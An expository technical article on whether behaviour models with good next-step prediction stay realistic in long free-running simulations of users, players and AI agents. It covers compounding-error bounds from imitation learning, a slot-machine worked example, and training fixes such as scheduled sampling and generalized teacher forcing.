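# Validating learned models of AI agents and users for long-run simulation

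## Predicting the next step and simulating a whole run

A behaviour model gives the probability of a person's or an AI agent's next action from what came before. The action may be a button press in a psychology experiment, a click in an online shop, a driver's turn of the wheel or a user's next message to a chatbot. Researchers fit such a model to records of real behaviour by adjusting its numbers until it gives high probability to the recorded actions. Some behaviour models consist of two equations with two or three adjustable numbers, and others are large language models with billions. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, describe behaviour models as equations that link what an experimenter can observe, such as stimuli and past outcomes, to behaviour "in the immediate future".

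Many people who use these models want to predict further ahead than that. Developers who test an AI assistant often have a language model play the user for a whole conversation. According to *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), the most common method is to prompt an assistant model to act as a user, though one can also fine-tune (train further) a model on the user's side of recorded conversations. Designers of shops and recommender systems want simulated customers who browse from the first click to the end of a session, and *UserArena* (2026) is a benchmark for such customers. Psychologists pilot experiments on simulated participants. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) describes a research cycle in which synthetic behaviour comes after the design of a task and before the search for a model that explains the results. Engineers who train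 self-driving cars and other robots in simulation need other road users, and an algorithm controls these in a typical simulator, according to *DriveE2E* (2025).

### One player and two slot machines

Take a player who chooses between two slot machines, A and B, for 100 rounds. Machine A pays out 80 per cent of the time and machine B 20 per cent, and after round 50 the odds swap without notice. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, used this task, and the simple learning model with which they generated artificial players will serve here as the behaviour model. It keeps a value for each machine, $V_A$ and $V_B$, both starting at 0.5. After each round the value of the chosen machine moves halfway towards the result, which counts as 1 for a payout and 0 for nothing. The gap between the two values then fixes the probability of choosing A:

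$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2.5\,(V_A - V_B)}}$$

Suppose a real player's record begins with a pull of A that earns a reward, a pull of B that doesn't, and another pull of A.

| Round | Recorded choice | Result | Model's probability of A | Probability of the recorded choice | Minus its natural log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | payout | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 2 | B | nothing | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
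| 3 | A | payout | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.25 |

In one-step prediction, the model receives the true history before each round and gives a probability for the next action only. The history for round 3 contains the player's actual pull of B, whatever probability the model gave in round 2.

The usual score, log loss, is computed from the last column. It is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the action that occurred, averaged over steps. Here it is 0.67, and lower is better. A coin toss would score 0.69, so we have learned almost nothing from three rounds. Even a perfect model scores above zero unless the player is perfectly predictable. For a player who picks A with probability 0.8 on every round, the best attainable log loss is about 0.50. Nobody knows the best attainable score for real people, so Wilson and Collins consider the average likelihood of limited value as an absolute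 measure of fit.

A free-running simulation starts from the same two values of 0.5 but does not use the record. In each round, the program draws a choice at random according to the model's probabilities, draws a payout according to the machine's odds and updates the values. The history therefore consists of the model's own earlier choices and the payouts that followed. Suppose the program draws A in round 1 and the machine pays, as in the record. The probability of A in round 2 is again 0.65, so the program will quite likely draw A a second time. If it does, the simulated player's history differs from the real player's from then on. The probability of A in round 3 is then 0.72 if the second pull pays and 0.42 if it does not.

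The rounds of a simulated run have no right answers, so researchers can't compute log loss. Instead, they look for behavioural signatures, which are patterns that real behaviour shows and a good simulation should reproduce. In this task, the obvious signature is a switch to machine B some rounds after the odds swap. Namazova and colleagues ran each model 32 times with different random seeds and tracked how often it chose the machine that had paid better at the start.

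The horizon is the number of steps that a simulation or prediction covers. One-step prediction has a horizon of 1 however long the record is, because the true history replaces the model's guess after every round. The full simulation has a horizon of 100. Horizons in between are also possible. For example, one could supply the record up to round 40, let the model run alone to round 60 and compare the results, which gives a horizon of 20.

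### Two meanings of "open-loop"

Different fields have their own names for these two procedures, and the name "open-loop" can mislead. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced Centaur, a language model that they fine-tuned on human choices from 160 experiments. They describe simulating it "in an open-loop fashion" when they feed its own responses back into it. Namazova and colleagues also use "open-loop" to mean this kind of free-running simulation.

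In driving research, "open-loop" means nearly the reverse. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) defines open-loop evaluation as a test on fixed scenarios in which the model's actions do not affect future states. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) distinguishes open-loop tests, which score a driving policy in situations that an expert driver got into, from closed-loop tests, which score it in situations that the policy itself brings about. An open-loop driving test is therefore similar to one-step prediction, although the model usually proposes a short path rather than a single action.

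Both uses of "open-loop" make sense, but they refer to different kinds of missing feedback. In the psychologists' simulations, no human data come in to correct the model, while in the driving tests, the world does not respond to the car. A reader who moves between the two literatures can easily mistake a result about one procedure for a result about the other. The terms already conflict within the cognitive literature. *S1CogBench* (Hou, 2026), a benchmark that tests small, fast decision models on psychology experiments, lists under "closed-loop actions" the same Centaur runs that Binz and colleagues call open-loop.

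Some tests combine simulation with replay. In *DriveE2E*, the simulator generates the tested car's sensor input, while the other vehicles follow recorded paths and do not react to that car.

Some papers use less ambiguous terms. Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin (2017) distinguish a model's predictive performance from its generative performance in *The Importance of Falsification in Computational Cognitive Modeling*. In *ACTUAL*, a paper on neural networks that generate text, Goyal, Ke and colleagues (2017) call simulating a whole run "free-running". Engineers who model physical systems use almost the same term, "free-run" output, in *A Bird's Eye View of Nonlinear System Identification* (2019).

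| Field | The record supplies the history | The model's own actions form the history |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive modelling | predictive performance | generative performance, "open-loop" simulation |
| Driving research | "open-loop" evaluation | "closed-loop" evaluation |
| Neural sequence models | teacher forcing (in training) | free-running |
| System identification | one-step-ahead prediction | simulated or free-run output |

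### The chain rule

There is a respectable mathematical reason to expect that a model which succeeds at one-step prediction will also succeed at free-running simulation. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole sequence is the product of its next-step probabilities. Write $a_t$ for the choice in round $t$, $r_t$ for the result, and $h_t$ for everything that happened before round $t$. Then

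$$P(a_1, r_1, \dots, a_T, r_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid h_t)\, P(r_t \mid h_t, a_t)$$

The behaviour model supplies the first factor in each pair, and the slot machine supplies the second. In the three recorded rounds, the first factors were 0.50, 0.35 and 0.78. Their product is about 0.14, and its negative logarithm is 2.0, the sum of the three losses in the table. So the average log loss multiplied by the number of rounds already scores the whole recorded sequence of choices.

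Suppose the model has every conditional probability exactly right and the simulated machines have the right odds. In round 1, the simulated choices and results then have the same distribution as the real ones. If the histories up to some round have the right distribution, the histories one round longer do too, because the next choice and result have the right probabilities given each history. Applying this step round by round shows that whole simulated runs of 100 rounds have the same distribution as real ones. Goyal and colleagues likewise point out that a neural network that gets every one-step-ahead prediction perfectly right also gets the joint distribution perfectly right.

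"Exact" here means that a large batch of simulated runs would be statistically indistinguishable from a large batch of real ones. A simulated player need not repeat the moves of any particular real player. The result also requires the program to draw actions according to their probabilities. A program that always takes the most probable action simulates a different, more rigid player. On a card-sorting test, Hou found that having every model take its most probable option changed which model was most accurate.

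The larger difficulty is that the model has to predict correctly after every possible history. With two choices and two results per round, there are 4 to the power of 99 possible histories before round 100, or about 4 followed by 59 zeros. Any set of records contains at most a tiny fraction of them, and log loss averages only over the histories that real players happened to produce. It also measures how probable the real sequences are according to the model, not how plausible the model's sequences would be coming from a person. A model can therefore give decent probability to what people did and still put much of its remaining probability on runs that no player would produce.

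### From good predictions to long simulations

Fitted models are never exact, so anyone who relies on a long simulation because of a good one-step score needs more than the chain rule. Researchers seldom spell out the extra assumptions. Palminteri and colleagues surveyed roughly 300 papers from six journals and found that up to 82 per cent of the studies with computational models reported no simulations of them. Most such studies, they argue, implicitly assume that a win on predictive scores shows that a model accounts for the behaviour of interest. One can reconstruct the argument for long simulations as follows:

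Premise 1: Small errors stay small. If the next-step probabilities are slightly wrong, a run of hundreds of steps is also only slightly wrong.

Premise 2: The model has learned what drives the behaviour, and does not lean on the supplied history.

Premise 3: The records to which researchers fitted the model cover the histories that the simulation will reach.

Premise 4: The task, the partner and the person stay as they were when the researchers collected the records.

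Conclusion: A model that predicts the next action well will also behave realistically in a long free-running simulation.

The claim that small errors stay small has some basis. In the slot-machine model, the weight of an old result halves each time the player returns to the same machine, so it is close to zero after ten returns, and one odd choice early on need not spoil the run. This may not hold for behaviour in general. Goyal and colleagues warn that even small deviations may push a free-running network into situations it never met in training, from which it may not recover. *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026) evaluated simulated users on 500 travel-booking workflows and reports that fidelity declines as the workflows grow longer. Fidelity there means following a prescribed procedure, not resembling a human.

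A behaviour model should use the history, but a real player's past choices already contain the player's reactions to everything that happened. A model can use those reactions to predict the next step well without representing how they came about. In a free-running simulation, the history contains no real player's choices to draw on. Engineers know a version of this problem. One-step-ahead output restarts from measured data at every step, so the model's own features are "somewhat hard to recognize" in it, as *A Bird's Eye View of Nonlinear System Identification* puts it.

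A simulation can reach situations that the recorded data barely cover. Most recorded players in the slot-machine task presumably find the better machine within a few rounds. If a simulated player stays on the poor one for forty rounds, hardly any record resembles that history, and the model's probabilities from then on are extrapolations. This can happen even if the task is unchanged, but it is more likely when the simulation is meant to explore, as when a psychologist tries a new experiment on simulated participants first.

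The last premise, that conditions stay the same, would matter even if the model were exact for the people in the records. Exact next-step probabilities after every possible history would stay correct with a different partner, provided that the person reacts only to what the history contains. They would no longer be correct if the person got tired or learned a better strategy, or if the task changed in a way that the history does not show. An ordinary fitted model can become inaccurate even when only the partner changes. The travel-booking study found that the fidelity of simulated users depended on the assistant they were talking to, and concluded that a simulator has to be assessed across several styles of assistant. This dependence is a problem because people usually build simulated users to test assistants that do not exist yet.

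A model can have a good log loss even if any of these premises fails. Testing on held-out data is only a limited check. Binz and colleagues held out 10 per cent of the participants in each experiment and scored Centaur on their choices, which guards against rewarding a model that merely memorised individual records. But the history given to Centaur still consisted of each held-out participant's own past choices, and these participants came from the same experiments as the training data.

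How much of the argument a researcher needs depends on what the model is used for. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) describes a search for psychological theories that ran its experiments on Centaur instead of on people. The resulting theories predicted held-out human behaviour better than the standard theories the search started from. The paper's explanation is that the simulated behaviour only had to be faithful where rival theories disagreed. Someone who wants to know how often users will abandon a new assistant after 200 exchanges can't rely on such selective accuracy, because that rate depends on the whole run.

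## How small errors accumulate in a simulation

The case for long simulations starts from the premise that small errors stay small, and the chain rule lets us check part of it on paper. Let $P$ be the distribution of real sequences and $Q$ the distribution of simulated ones, and suppose the simulated slot machines have the right odds. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D(P\,\|\,Q)$ measures how far $Q$ is from $P$. It is the average, over real sequences, of the logarithm of $P$ divided by $Q$, and its unit is the nat if the logarithm is natural. Both probabilities are products over rounds. The payout factors are the same in both, so they cancel, and the logarithm turns the remaining product into a sum:

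$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{h_t \sim P}\Big[ D\big(p(\cdot \mid h_t)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid h_t)\big) \Big]$$

Here $p(\cdot \mid h_t)$ gives the real player's probabilities for the next choice after history $h_t$, and $q(\cdot \mid h_t)$ gives the model's. Each term is the expected divergence for a single choice after a true history. It equals the amount by which the model's log loss in that round exceeds the lowest attainable. If the excess is 0.001 nats per round, the divergence between whole sequences is 0.1 nats after 100 rounds and 1 nat after 1,000.

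This seems to support relying on one-step scores, because the sum includes no model-generated history and grows only in proportion to the horizon.

The total variation distance is easier to interpret than a divergence in nats. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any one event, such as a switch to machine B within ten rounds of the swap. Pinsker's inequality limits this distance to $\sqrt{D(P\,\|\,Q)/2}$, which gives the following upper limits.

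| Excess log loss per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 nats | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 0.001 nats | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| 0.01 nats | 0.22 | 0.71 | no limit below 1 |

A model that gives machine A a probability of 0.782 when the player picks it with probability 0.8 has an excess of about 0.001 nats, which is already a very good fit. Even so, if half of real players switch within ten rounds of the swap, a 100-step simulation could put that share anywhere between 28 and 72 per cent without violating the limit. At 1,000 steps, the limit rules out almost nothing.

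These are upper limits, and the actual distance may be far smaller. They are also hard to apply to people, because the excess log loss can't be computed without knowing the best attainable log loss. Even the log loss is hard to measure this precisely. For the player who picks A with probability 0.8, the standard error of the log loss falls to 0.001 only after about 300,000 recorded choices. The calculation is more practical for an artificial player or an AI agent whose true action probabilities the researcher can compute.

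### A trap that hardly affects log loss

Suppose real players never get stuck. A model matches them perfectly, except that in every round it has a 0.01 probability of starting to press a dead key and never stopping. Every recorded choice gets 0.99 times the probability it should get, so log loss rises by $-\ln 0.99$, or about 0.01 nats. For the player who picks A with probability 0.8, it goes from 0.50 to 0.51. Few researchers would reject a model over that difference. Yet after 100 steps, $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63 per cent, of simulated runs are stuck, and after 1,000 steps practically all of them are. Pinsker's limit for 100 steps is 0.71, not far above the actual 0.63.

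Another model never gets stuck but gives A a probability of 0.74 instead of 0.8. Its log loss is also 0.51, so the one-step score does not distinguish it from the model that gets stuck. In a free-running simulation it picks A in about 74 per cent of rounds, whether the run lasts 100 rounds or 10,000. Over a long enough run, counting the A choices would distinguish this simulated player from the real one, so the total variation distance approaches 1 here too. But for most purposes a simulated player who picks A slightly too rarely is a usable stand-in, unlike one who presses a dead key for ever.

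The trap barely changes log loss because the records contain no history in which anyone pressed the dead key. What the model does after the first press therefore has no effect on the score. If we give the trapped model a 10 per cent chance per round of returning to normal play, its log loss stays exactly the same, but the share of runs that are stuck now settles at about 9 per cent. So the long-run behaviour depends heavily on a probability that one-step testing on these records cannot measure.

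The opposite mistake is much easier to catch. If real players pressed the dead key once in 100 rounds and the model gave this a probability of zero, the first such press would make log loss infinite. Fitting by log loss therefore favours models that give some probability to things people never do over models that rule out something people occasionally do. Goyal and colleagues describe the same effect in neural networks that generate text, where the usual training objective tends to favour a model that overestimates its uncertainty, which can produce unrealistic samples.

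### Imitation learning and the quadratic bound

Much of the theory on this problem comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns a task from an expert's demonstrations. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, fits a model that predicts the expert's next action. Fitting a behaviour model to records is the same procedure, with the recorded person as the expert. The theory usually measures how much reward the learner loses compared with the expert. Here the reward can be any score for a run, such as the number of steps on which a simulated player behaves normally.

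*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) restates a classic bound on the loss from imitating an expert, which goes back to Ross and Bagnell (2010). In its simplest form, the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, and each step earns between 0 and 1. If the learner disagrees with the expert on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of steps in the situations the expert encounters, it loses at most about $\varepsilon H^2$ over $H$ steps. The bound grows with the square of $H$ because the first mistake can happen at any of the $H$ steps, and a single mistake can take the learner into situations the demonstrations never covered, where it may lose everything for the rest of the run.

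If the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting stuck in the trap at each step, it loses half a step on average in a run of 100 steps and about 48 steps in a run of 1,000. A run ten times as long therefore loses nearly a hundred times as many steps. Foster and colleagues report that Ross and Bagnell found problems with only three states that reach the bound, so it can't be improved in general.

In 2011, Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger. The learner acts on its own for a while, and the expert then gives the right action for each situation the learner reached. The learner also trains on these corrections, so its training data include the situations its own mistakes lead to, which are missing from ordinary demonstrations.

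How much DAgger helps depends on the task. Foster and colleagues measure this with a recoverability parameter $\mu$, the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The bound for DAgger is proportional to $\mu H$, where $H$ is the horizon. If the expert can recover from any mistake with a small, fixed loss, the total loss grows only linearly with $H$. If a single mistake can ruin the whole run, $\mu$ is as large as $H$ and the bound is quadratic again. The analysis also assumes that the learner's candidate models include the expert's rule for choosing actions, called its policy.

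It is not obvious how to collect such corrections for a behaviour model of people. The players in an old dataset are no longer available to say what they would have done in a simulated history. Researchers could ask new participants, but reading a transcript of forty rounds on the poor machine is different from having just played them. Collecting corrections is easier when the model imitates an AI agent that the researcher can still run, because the researcher can give the agent the simulated history and record its next action.

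### Longer records and log loss

The quadratic bound looks discouraging for anyone with nothing but old records. Foster and colleagues show that it is too pessimistic in some important cases. The older analysis concerns learners that minimise the number of wrong predictions. They analyse learners that minimise log loss, and for a deterministic expert they prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

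$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \le 8R \cdot \frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The left side is the expert's expected reward minus the learner's. On the right, $R$ is the largest total reward a run can earn, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate models and $n$ is the number of recorded runs. The horizon $H$ does not appear explicitly, so if a run earns a single point for ending normally, the bound is the same for 100 steps as for 1,000. If every step can earn a point, then $R = H$ and the bound grows linearly with $H$.

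This is consistent with the trap example. A fixed error of 0.01 nats a step still accumulates as before, but longer records make it easier to detect. Ten recorded runs of 100 steps contain 1,000 choices, and a model without the trap gives those choices a probability about 23,000 times higher than the model with the trap does. Fitting by log loss will therefore select the model without the trap, provided it is among the candidates. As the recorded runs get longer, the error per step shrinks, which compensates for the larger number of steps over which it accumulates.

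The proof depends on the probability that the learner and the expert ever choose differently during a run. Their histories are identical until they first disagree, so this probability is the same whichever one is in control, and the expert's records are enough to bound it.

This result assumes that the recorded runs are as long as the simulated ones, that the model uses the same parameters at every step, as transformers do, and that the expert is deterministic, which people are not. With separate parameters for each step, the quadratic growth returns. For an expert who acts partly at random, Foster and colleagues prove a weaker bound, in which the loss falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. If every step can earn a point, the number of recorded runs needed to keep the total loss below a fixed level may then grow with the square of the horizon. The average loss per step need not grow, however,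 and for many simulations this average is more relevant.

The most doubtful assumption for behaviour models is that the candidates include the expert's exact policy. It seems very unlikely that anyone plays slot machines exactly as a model with two values and a fixed learning rate does. A large language model can represent far more rules, but that does not guarantee the right one is among them. Foster and colleagues extend their guarantees to imperfect candidates, but leave a thorough study of that case outside the paper's scope.

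Their experiments fit the theory. They trained imitators on a simulated walking robot and on the Atari game BeamRider, varied the length of the runs, and scaled the rewards so that longer runs could not earn more. The imitator's shortfall relative to the expert did not grow with run length for the robot and shrank slightly in the game. Performance in text generation was also largely independent of run length, although those results were more mixed. The experts for the robot and the game were AI policies trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error on a reward). A neural network can presumably represent such a policy much more closely than it can a person.

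### Actions on a continuous scale

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) point out in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the earlier bounds depend on matching the expert exactly with high probability. A model can exactly match a discrete choice, such as whether a slot-machine player picks machine A, but it cannot meet this condition for a deterministic expert with continuous actions. If a driver turns the wheel by 3.1 degrees and the model predicted 3.0, the prediction counts as wrong, and so will practically every other prediction, however good the model becomes.

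They then prove that the error can far exceed the quadratic bound. In the problems they construct, the physical system is stable, both when left alone and under the expert's control, so the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially. The expert is smooth and deterministic. The learner is trained only on demonstrations, without access to the physics, and its policy must be a smooth function of the current state plus, at most, noise independent of the state. The learner's error can be small in the situations the expert visits, but when the learner acts on its own, the error is larger by a factor proportional to $1.05^H$, until it reaches a ceiling. The value of $1.05^H$ is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

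The construction uses two physical systems that the learner cannot distinguish using the demonstrations alone. Each system has its own expert, who keeps it stable but would destabilise the other. Any attempt to imitate the expert therefore destabilises one of the systems. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not imitate the expert. In a numerical experiment on such a system, policies that applied no control or random control made larger errors than the learned policies at first, but ended up performing better than all of them.

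This construction no longer works if the policy commits to a short series of actions at a time, which robotics researchers call action chunking, or if the policy's randomness varies with the state, as in diffusion models. Demonstrations that cover a sufficiently wide range of situations also help, and so does knowledge of the physics. But if the system itself may be unstable, there are problems where errors grow exponentially for any method that learns from demonstrations alone.

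The theorem shows that such problems exist, not that they are common. The simulated walker in the experiments by Foster and colleagues also has continuous actions, yet its imitators did not get worse as the horizon grew. Human steering is also partly random, so a model of a person can match the distribution of movements closely without matching any single movement. Still, the theorem undermines a natural defence of long simulations, that a stable environment will keep small model errors from growing.

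### When errors fade and when they explode

The environment and the model form a loop, and how errors accumulate depends on that loop's stability. Suppose that at every step the loop multiplies the existing error by a factor $a$, and the simulation then adds a new error of 0.01, always in the same direction.

| Factor $a$ | Error after 10 steps | Error after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
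| 1 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| 1.05 | 0.13 | 26 |

With a factor of 0.9, old errors fade as new ones arrive, and the total never exceeds 0.1. With a factor of 1.05, the total grows without limit. After ten steps the three cases look much alike, so a short test might not distinguish them.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove a general version of the stable case. If the learned policy and the environment together form a loop in which disturbances shrink exponentially, the execution error is at most a constant times the one-step error, however long the run. But one usually cannot verify this condition from the records, because they show the loop with the real person in it, not the model.

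In the slot-machine model, a simulated player can recover from wrongly undervaluing a machine. The two values can differ by at most 1, so the probability of choosing the less valued machine never falls below 0.076, and the player will try it again after at most about 13 rounds on average. But the multiplier of 2.5 in the choice formula is fitted. If it were 10, the average wait could be as long as 22,000 rounds, and the player could stay on the poor machine for the whole simulation.

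Neuroscience offers a real example of a well-fitted model with an unstable loop. Arribas, Zhao and Park (2020), in *Rescuing neural spike train models from bad MLE*, studied models of spike trains, which are records of when a neuron fires. The standard model predicts the number of spikes in the next short interval from the stimulus and the neuron's recent spikes:

$$\text{expected spikes} = \exp\big(\text{weighted recent spikes} + \text{weighted stimulus} + \text{constant}\big)$$

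If the weights on recent spikes are positive, each spike makes further spikes more likely, and the exponential function amplifies the effect. This does little harm in one-step prediction, because the model's input is the recorded spikes of the real neuron, whose firing slows after a burst. In a free-running simulation, the model's input is its own spikes, so a burst can keep triggering more spikes.

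Arribas and colleagues fitted this model to 50 trials from a monkey making perceptual decisions and kept another 50 for testing. They chose the parameters that gave the recorded spikes the highest likelihood, which is the same as the lowest log loss. The model fitted both sets of trials well, but when it ran freely, the average firing rate in 4.4 per cent of simulated trials was more than three times the highest rate in any recorded trial. The highest-likelihood models also diverged on two smaller datasets, one from another part of a monkey's brain and one from human cortex.

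Here an ordinary fitting procedure produced the same trap. Even rare runaways can distort averages. In one of the repaired models, only about 0.1 per cent of simulated trials ran away, but they had a big effect on the average autocorrelation (the tendency of spikes to follow earlier spikes at given delays). Many behaviour models have the same structure as these neuron models. For example, a model in which each purchase makes the next more likely could run away in the same way.

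Simple linear models have an exact test for stability. If the next value is $a$ times the previous one plus noise, the simulation is stable when $a$ is between −1 and 1 and unstable outside that range. For non-linear models, such as the spike model, researchers generally have to run the simulation to find out whether it is stable.

### Training on the model's own output

Arribas and colleagues repaired their model by also fitting its free-running behaviour. At each fitting step, they generated a batch of spike trains from the model, compared certain averages with those in the recordings, and added the difference to the log loss as a penalty. All the resulting models were more stable than the original, and in one version none of the sampled trials ran away.

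The repair made every penalised model fit the training trials slightly less well, and the features each model reproduced depended on which averages the researchers had chosen to compare. The most stable version did worse on some other statistics. One penalised model assigned the test trials a higher likelihood than the original did, so better simulation does not always conflict with better prediction.

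Machine learning researchers have long known about the mismatch between training and simulation. Networks that generate sequences usually learn by teacher forcing, in which they receive the true sequence so far and predict only the next element. In 2015, Bengio and colleagues proposed scheduled sampling, which sometimes replaces the true element with one the network generated, so that the network also trains on inputs containing its own mistakes.

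Scheduled sampling can teach a model to connect a history with a response that never followed it. Suppose the training program takes the three recorded rounds at the slot machines and replaces the pull of B in round 2 with a simulated A. The target for round 3 is still the recorded A, which the player chose after a disappointing pull of B. Nobody knows what the player would have done after two pulls of A. Huszár showed in 2015 that scheduled sampling may fail to reach the correct model even with unlimited data.

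Lamb, Goyal and colleagues (2016), in *Professor Forcing*, avoided this mismatch by not requiring any particular next element after a simulated history. They trained a second network, the discriminator, to tell from the first network's internal activity whether the first network was receiving true data or running on its own output. The first network was trained to predict the data and to make its activity in the two modes indistinguishable to the discriminator. On a benchmark of English text, prediction improved only slightly, from 1.50 to 1.48 bits per character, and training took three times as long. When the network worked with whole words instead of characters, the method made no difference to prediction. The benefit was clearer in long samples, which Lamb and colleagues judged to be better and human raters also preferred.

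Both methods keep the ordinary prediction score in the objective because making the two modes agree is not enough. Arribas and colleagues note that a model that ignores the history entirely behaves identically in both modes, but it would be useless as a model of learning.

A current successor of teacher forcing blends true and simulated histories at every step. Hess, Götz and Durstewitz (2026), in *Parallel-in-Time Training of Recurrent Neural Networks for Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, use a method called generalized teacher forcing. The network has an internal state $z$, and from the data one can estimate what that state should be, $\bar z$. During training the network continues from

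$$\tilde z = (1-\alpha)\,z + \alpha\,\bar z$$

With $\alpha = 1$ the data completely replace the network's own state, and with $\alpha = 0$ the network runs freely. In the simplest version of the method, any value in between multiplies the network's accumulated error by $1-\alpha$ at each step. If the loop would otherwise multiply errors by 1.5, an $\alpha$ of 0.4 reduces that factor to 0.9. Training therefore exposes the network to the effects of its own errors while keeping those errors from growing out of control.

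Hess and colleagues combined this with a way of computing many time steps in parallel, which made training up to 870 times faster and allowed training sequences of nearly 100,000 steps. The long sequences substantially improved the simulated long-run statistics when the data contained slow processes. They model physical and biological systems, many of them chaotic. In a chaotic system, even a tiny error grows until the simulated path no longer resembles the real one, so a good model has to reproduce the long-run statistics rather than the path. The same standard makes sense for simulated people. It is less clear whether the method would work for them, because it requires estimating the internal state from the data, and a single button press is weak evidence of a person's state of mind.

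### An error curve from a humanoid robot

Few of these results show how error grows from one horizon to the next. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) report a curve of this growth in *BeJEPA*, for a humanoid robot controller they built. Part of the controller is a network that predicts the robot's next state from its current state and action. They trained this network only on single steps. To test it over longer horizons, they gave it one measured state of the real robot, then fed each prediction back in as the next current state for up to 64 steps of 20 milliseconds each, or 1.28 seconds in total.

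The squared error in the network's internal description of the state, averaged over the tests, grew roughly in proportion to time, as one would expect if errors in random directions added up. Errors that all pointed the same way would make the squared error grow with the square of time, but a quadratic curve fitted the data hardly any better than a straight line. The robot's predicted position and heading, however, stayed close to the truth for about eight steps, or 160 milliseconds, and then drifted substantially. How quickly a simulation deteriorates therefore depends on which output one measures.

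The test was also easier than a free-running simulation of behaviour because the network predicted the state of the robot's body, while the actions came from the record. An error in the predicted position therefore could not cause a wrong action and, in turn, a further error in position. By contrast, if a simulated user misremembers the conversation, its next message will depend on the mistake.

Yan and colleagues conclude that the network is a local model and not a reliable long-range simulator, so their controller plans between 3 and 24 steps ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again from a new measurement. To look further ahead, it uses a separate network that learned to predict a weighted average of future states without simulating the steps in between. Someone who only wants to know how many users will eventually give up could likewise fit a model to that outcome. Such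 a model would avoid compounding error, but it could not simulate the user in a conversation with a new assistant.

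## Predicting well by copying past choices

Suppose a player in the slot-machine task starts on machine A, stays there past the swap after round 50, and moves to machine B for good in round 56. After the first round, this player repeats the previous choice 98 times and switches once. A behaviour model with a single number fits this record very well: repeat the last choice with probability 98/99. Its average log loss over the 99 rounds is

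$$-\frac{98\ln\frac{98}{99} + \ln\frac{1}{99}}{99} \approx 0.056$$

Guessing at random between the two machines gives a loss of 0.693 nats per round. The learning model that keeps a value for each machine can't predict this player as well as copying past choices does. With a multiplier of 2.5, it never gives any choice a probability above 0.924, so its loss is at least 0.079 nats in every round and usually far more.

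Yet the repetition model does not use payouts. In a free-running simulation with a random first choice, simulated players spend half their time on each machine on average, both before and after the swap. Fewer than 5 per cent of them choose A in round 50 and B in round 60, and 37 per cent never switch. The real player can expect about 77 payouts in 100 rounds, compared with 50 for a simulated player. The simulation reproduces the average number of switches, which is one, but not their timing.

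The model scores well because its input includes the player's past choices. The player noticed that the odds had changed and switched to B, so from round 57 on the model confidently predicts B. The switch itself adds 4.6 nats to the model's total loss, but only 0.046 to the average over 99 rounds. So the one choice in the record that depended on payouts barely affects the average log loss. Reversing the rewards, as Namazova and colleagues did to test Centaur, is a good way to expose copying, because a model that copies past choices will keep predicting the old choice until the player switches.

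### The Erev–Haruvy critique

Researchers who model learning from repeated payoffs have long known about this problem. They can fit a learning model one step ahead, or they can let it run freely and choose the parameters that make its simulated choices resemble the real ones overall. According to Yechiam and Rakow's *The effect of foregone payoffs on choices from experience*, Erev and Haruvy showed in 2005 that these two methods can give significantly different parameters. Erev and Haruvy argued that one-step fitting relies too much on actual past choices, which leads to over-fitting and worse predictions of behaviour in other tasks.

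If a model were exactly right, both methods would give the same parameters, given enough data. A large difference between their estimates therefore suggests that the model is wrong somewhere, even if its one-step score is good.

Yechiam and Ert (2007), in *Evaluating the reliance on past choices in adaptive learning models*, give two reasons why most learning models rely on past choices. First, in most of these models, choosing an option can raise its value. Second, a player's past choice is evidence of what that player found attractive, for whatever reason. Yechiam and Ert compare past choices to "crutches" that guide a model towards correct predictions.

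Data can give strong evidence that players are attracted to their past choices even when nobody has a habit of repeating. Suppose half of all players pick A with probability 0.9 in every round and the other half with probability 0.1, perhaps because they like the colour of a button. Overall, 82 per cent of choices match the one before. A repetition model fitted to all players together will predict fairly well, at about 0.47 nats a round. But in a free-running simulation, its players change machines every five or six rounds on average, while the real players keep their preference for the whole run.

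Copying past choices matters even more when the task changes. A parameter that describes how strongly someone reacts to a loss should still be informative when the payoffs are different, but one that mainly describes how often someone pressed the same button twice may not be. According to Yechiam and Ert's account of the critique, a model that relies more on past choices gives less weight to payoffs, which seem much more useful for predicting behaviour in new tasks.

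### The delta rule and the decay rule

Some models copy more easily than others. Yechiam and Ert compared two learning rules that differ in what happens to the options a player does not choose. Both rules keep a value $V_j$ for each option $j$. Let $u$ be the payoff in the current round, after weighting gains and losses. Under the delta rule, only the chosen option changes:

$$V_j \leftarrow \begin{cases} V_j + \eta\,(u - V_j) & \text{if } j \text{ was chosen} \\ V_j & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

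The learning rate $\eta$ lies between 0 and 1. The slot-machine model with two values is a delta rule with $\eta = 0.5$. Under the decay rule, every value shrinks in every round, and the payoff is added to the chosen option:

$$V_j \leftarrow \begin{cases} \phi V_j + u & \text{if } j \text{ was chosen} \\ \phi V_j & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

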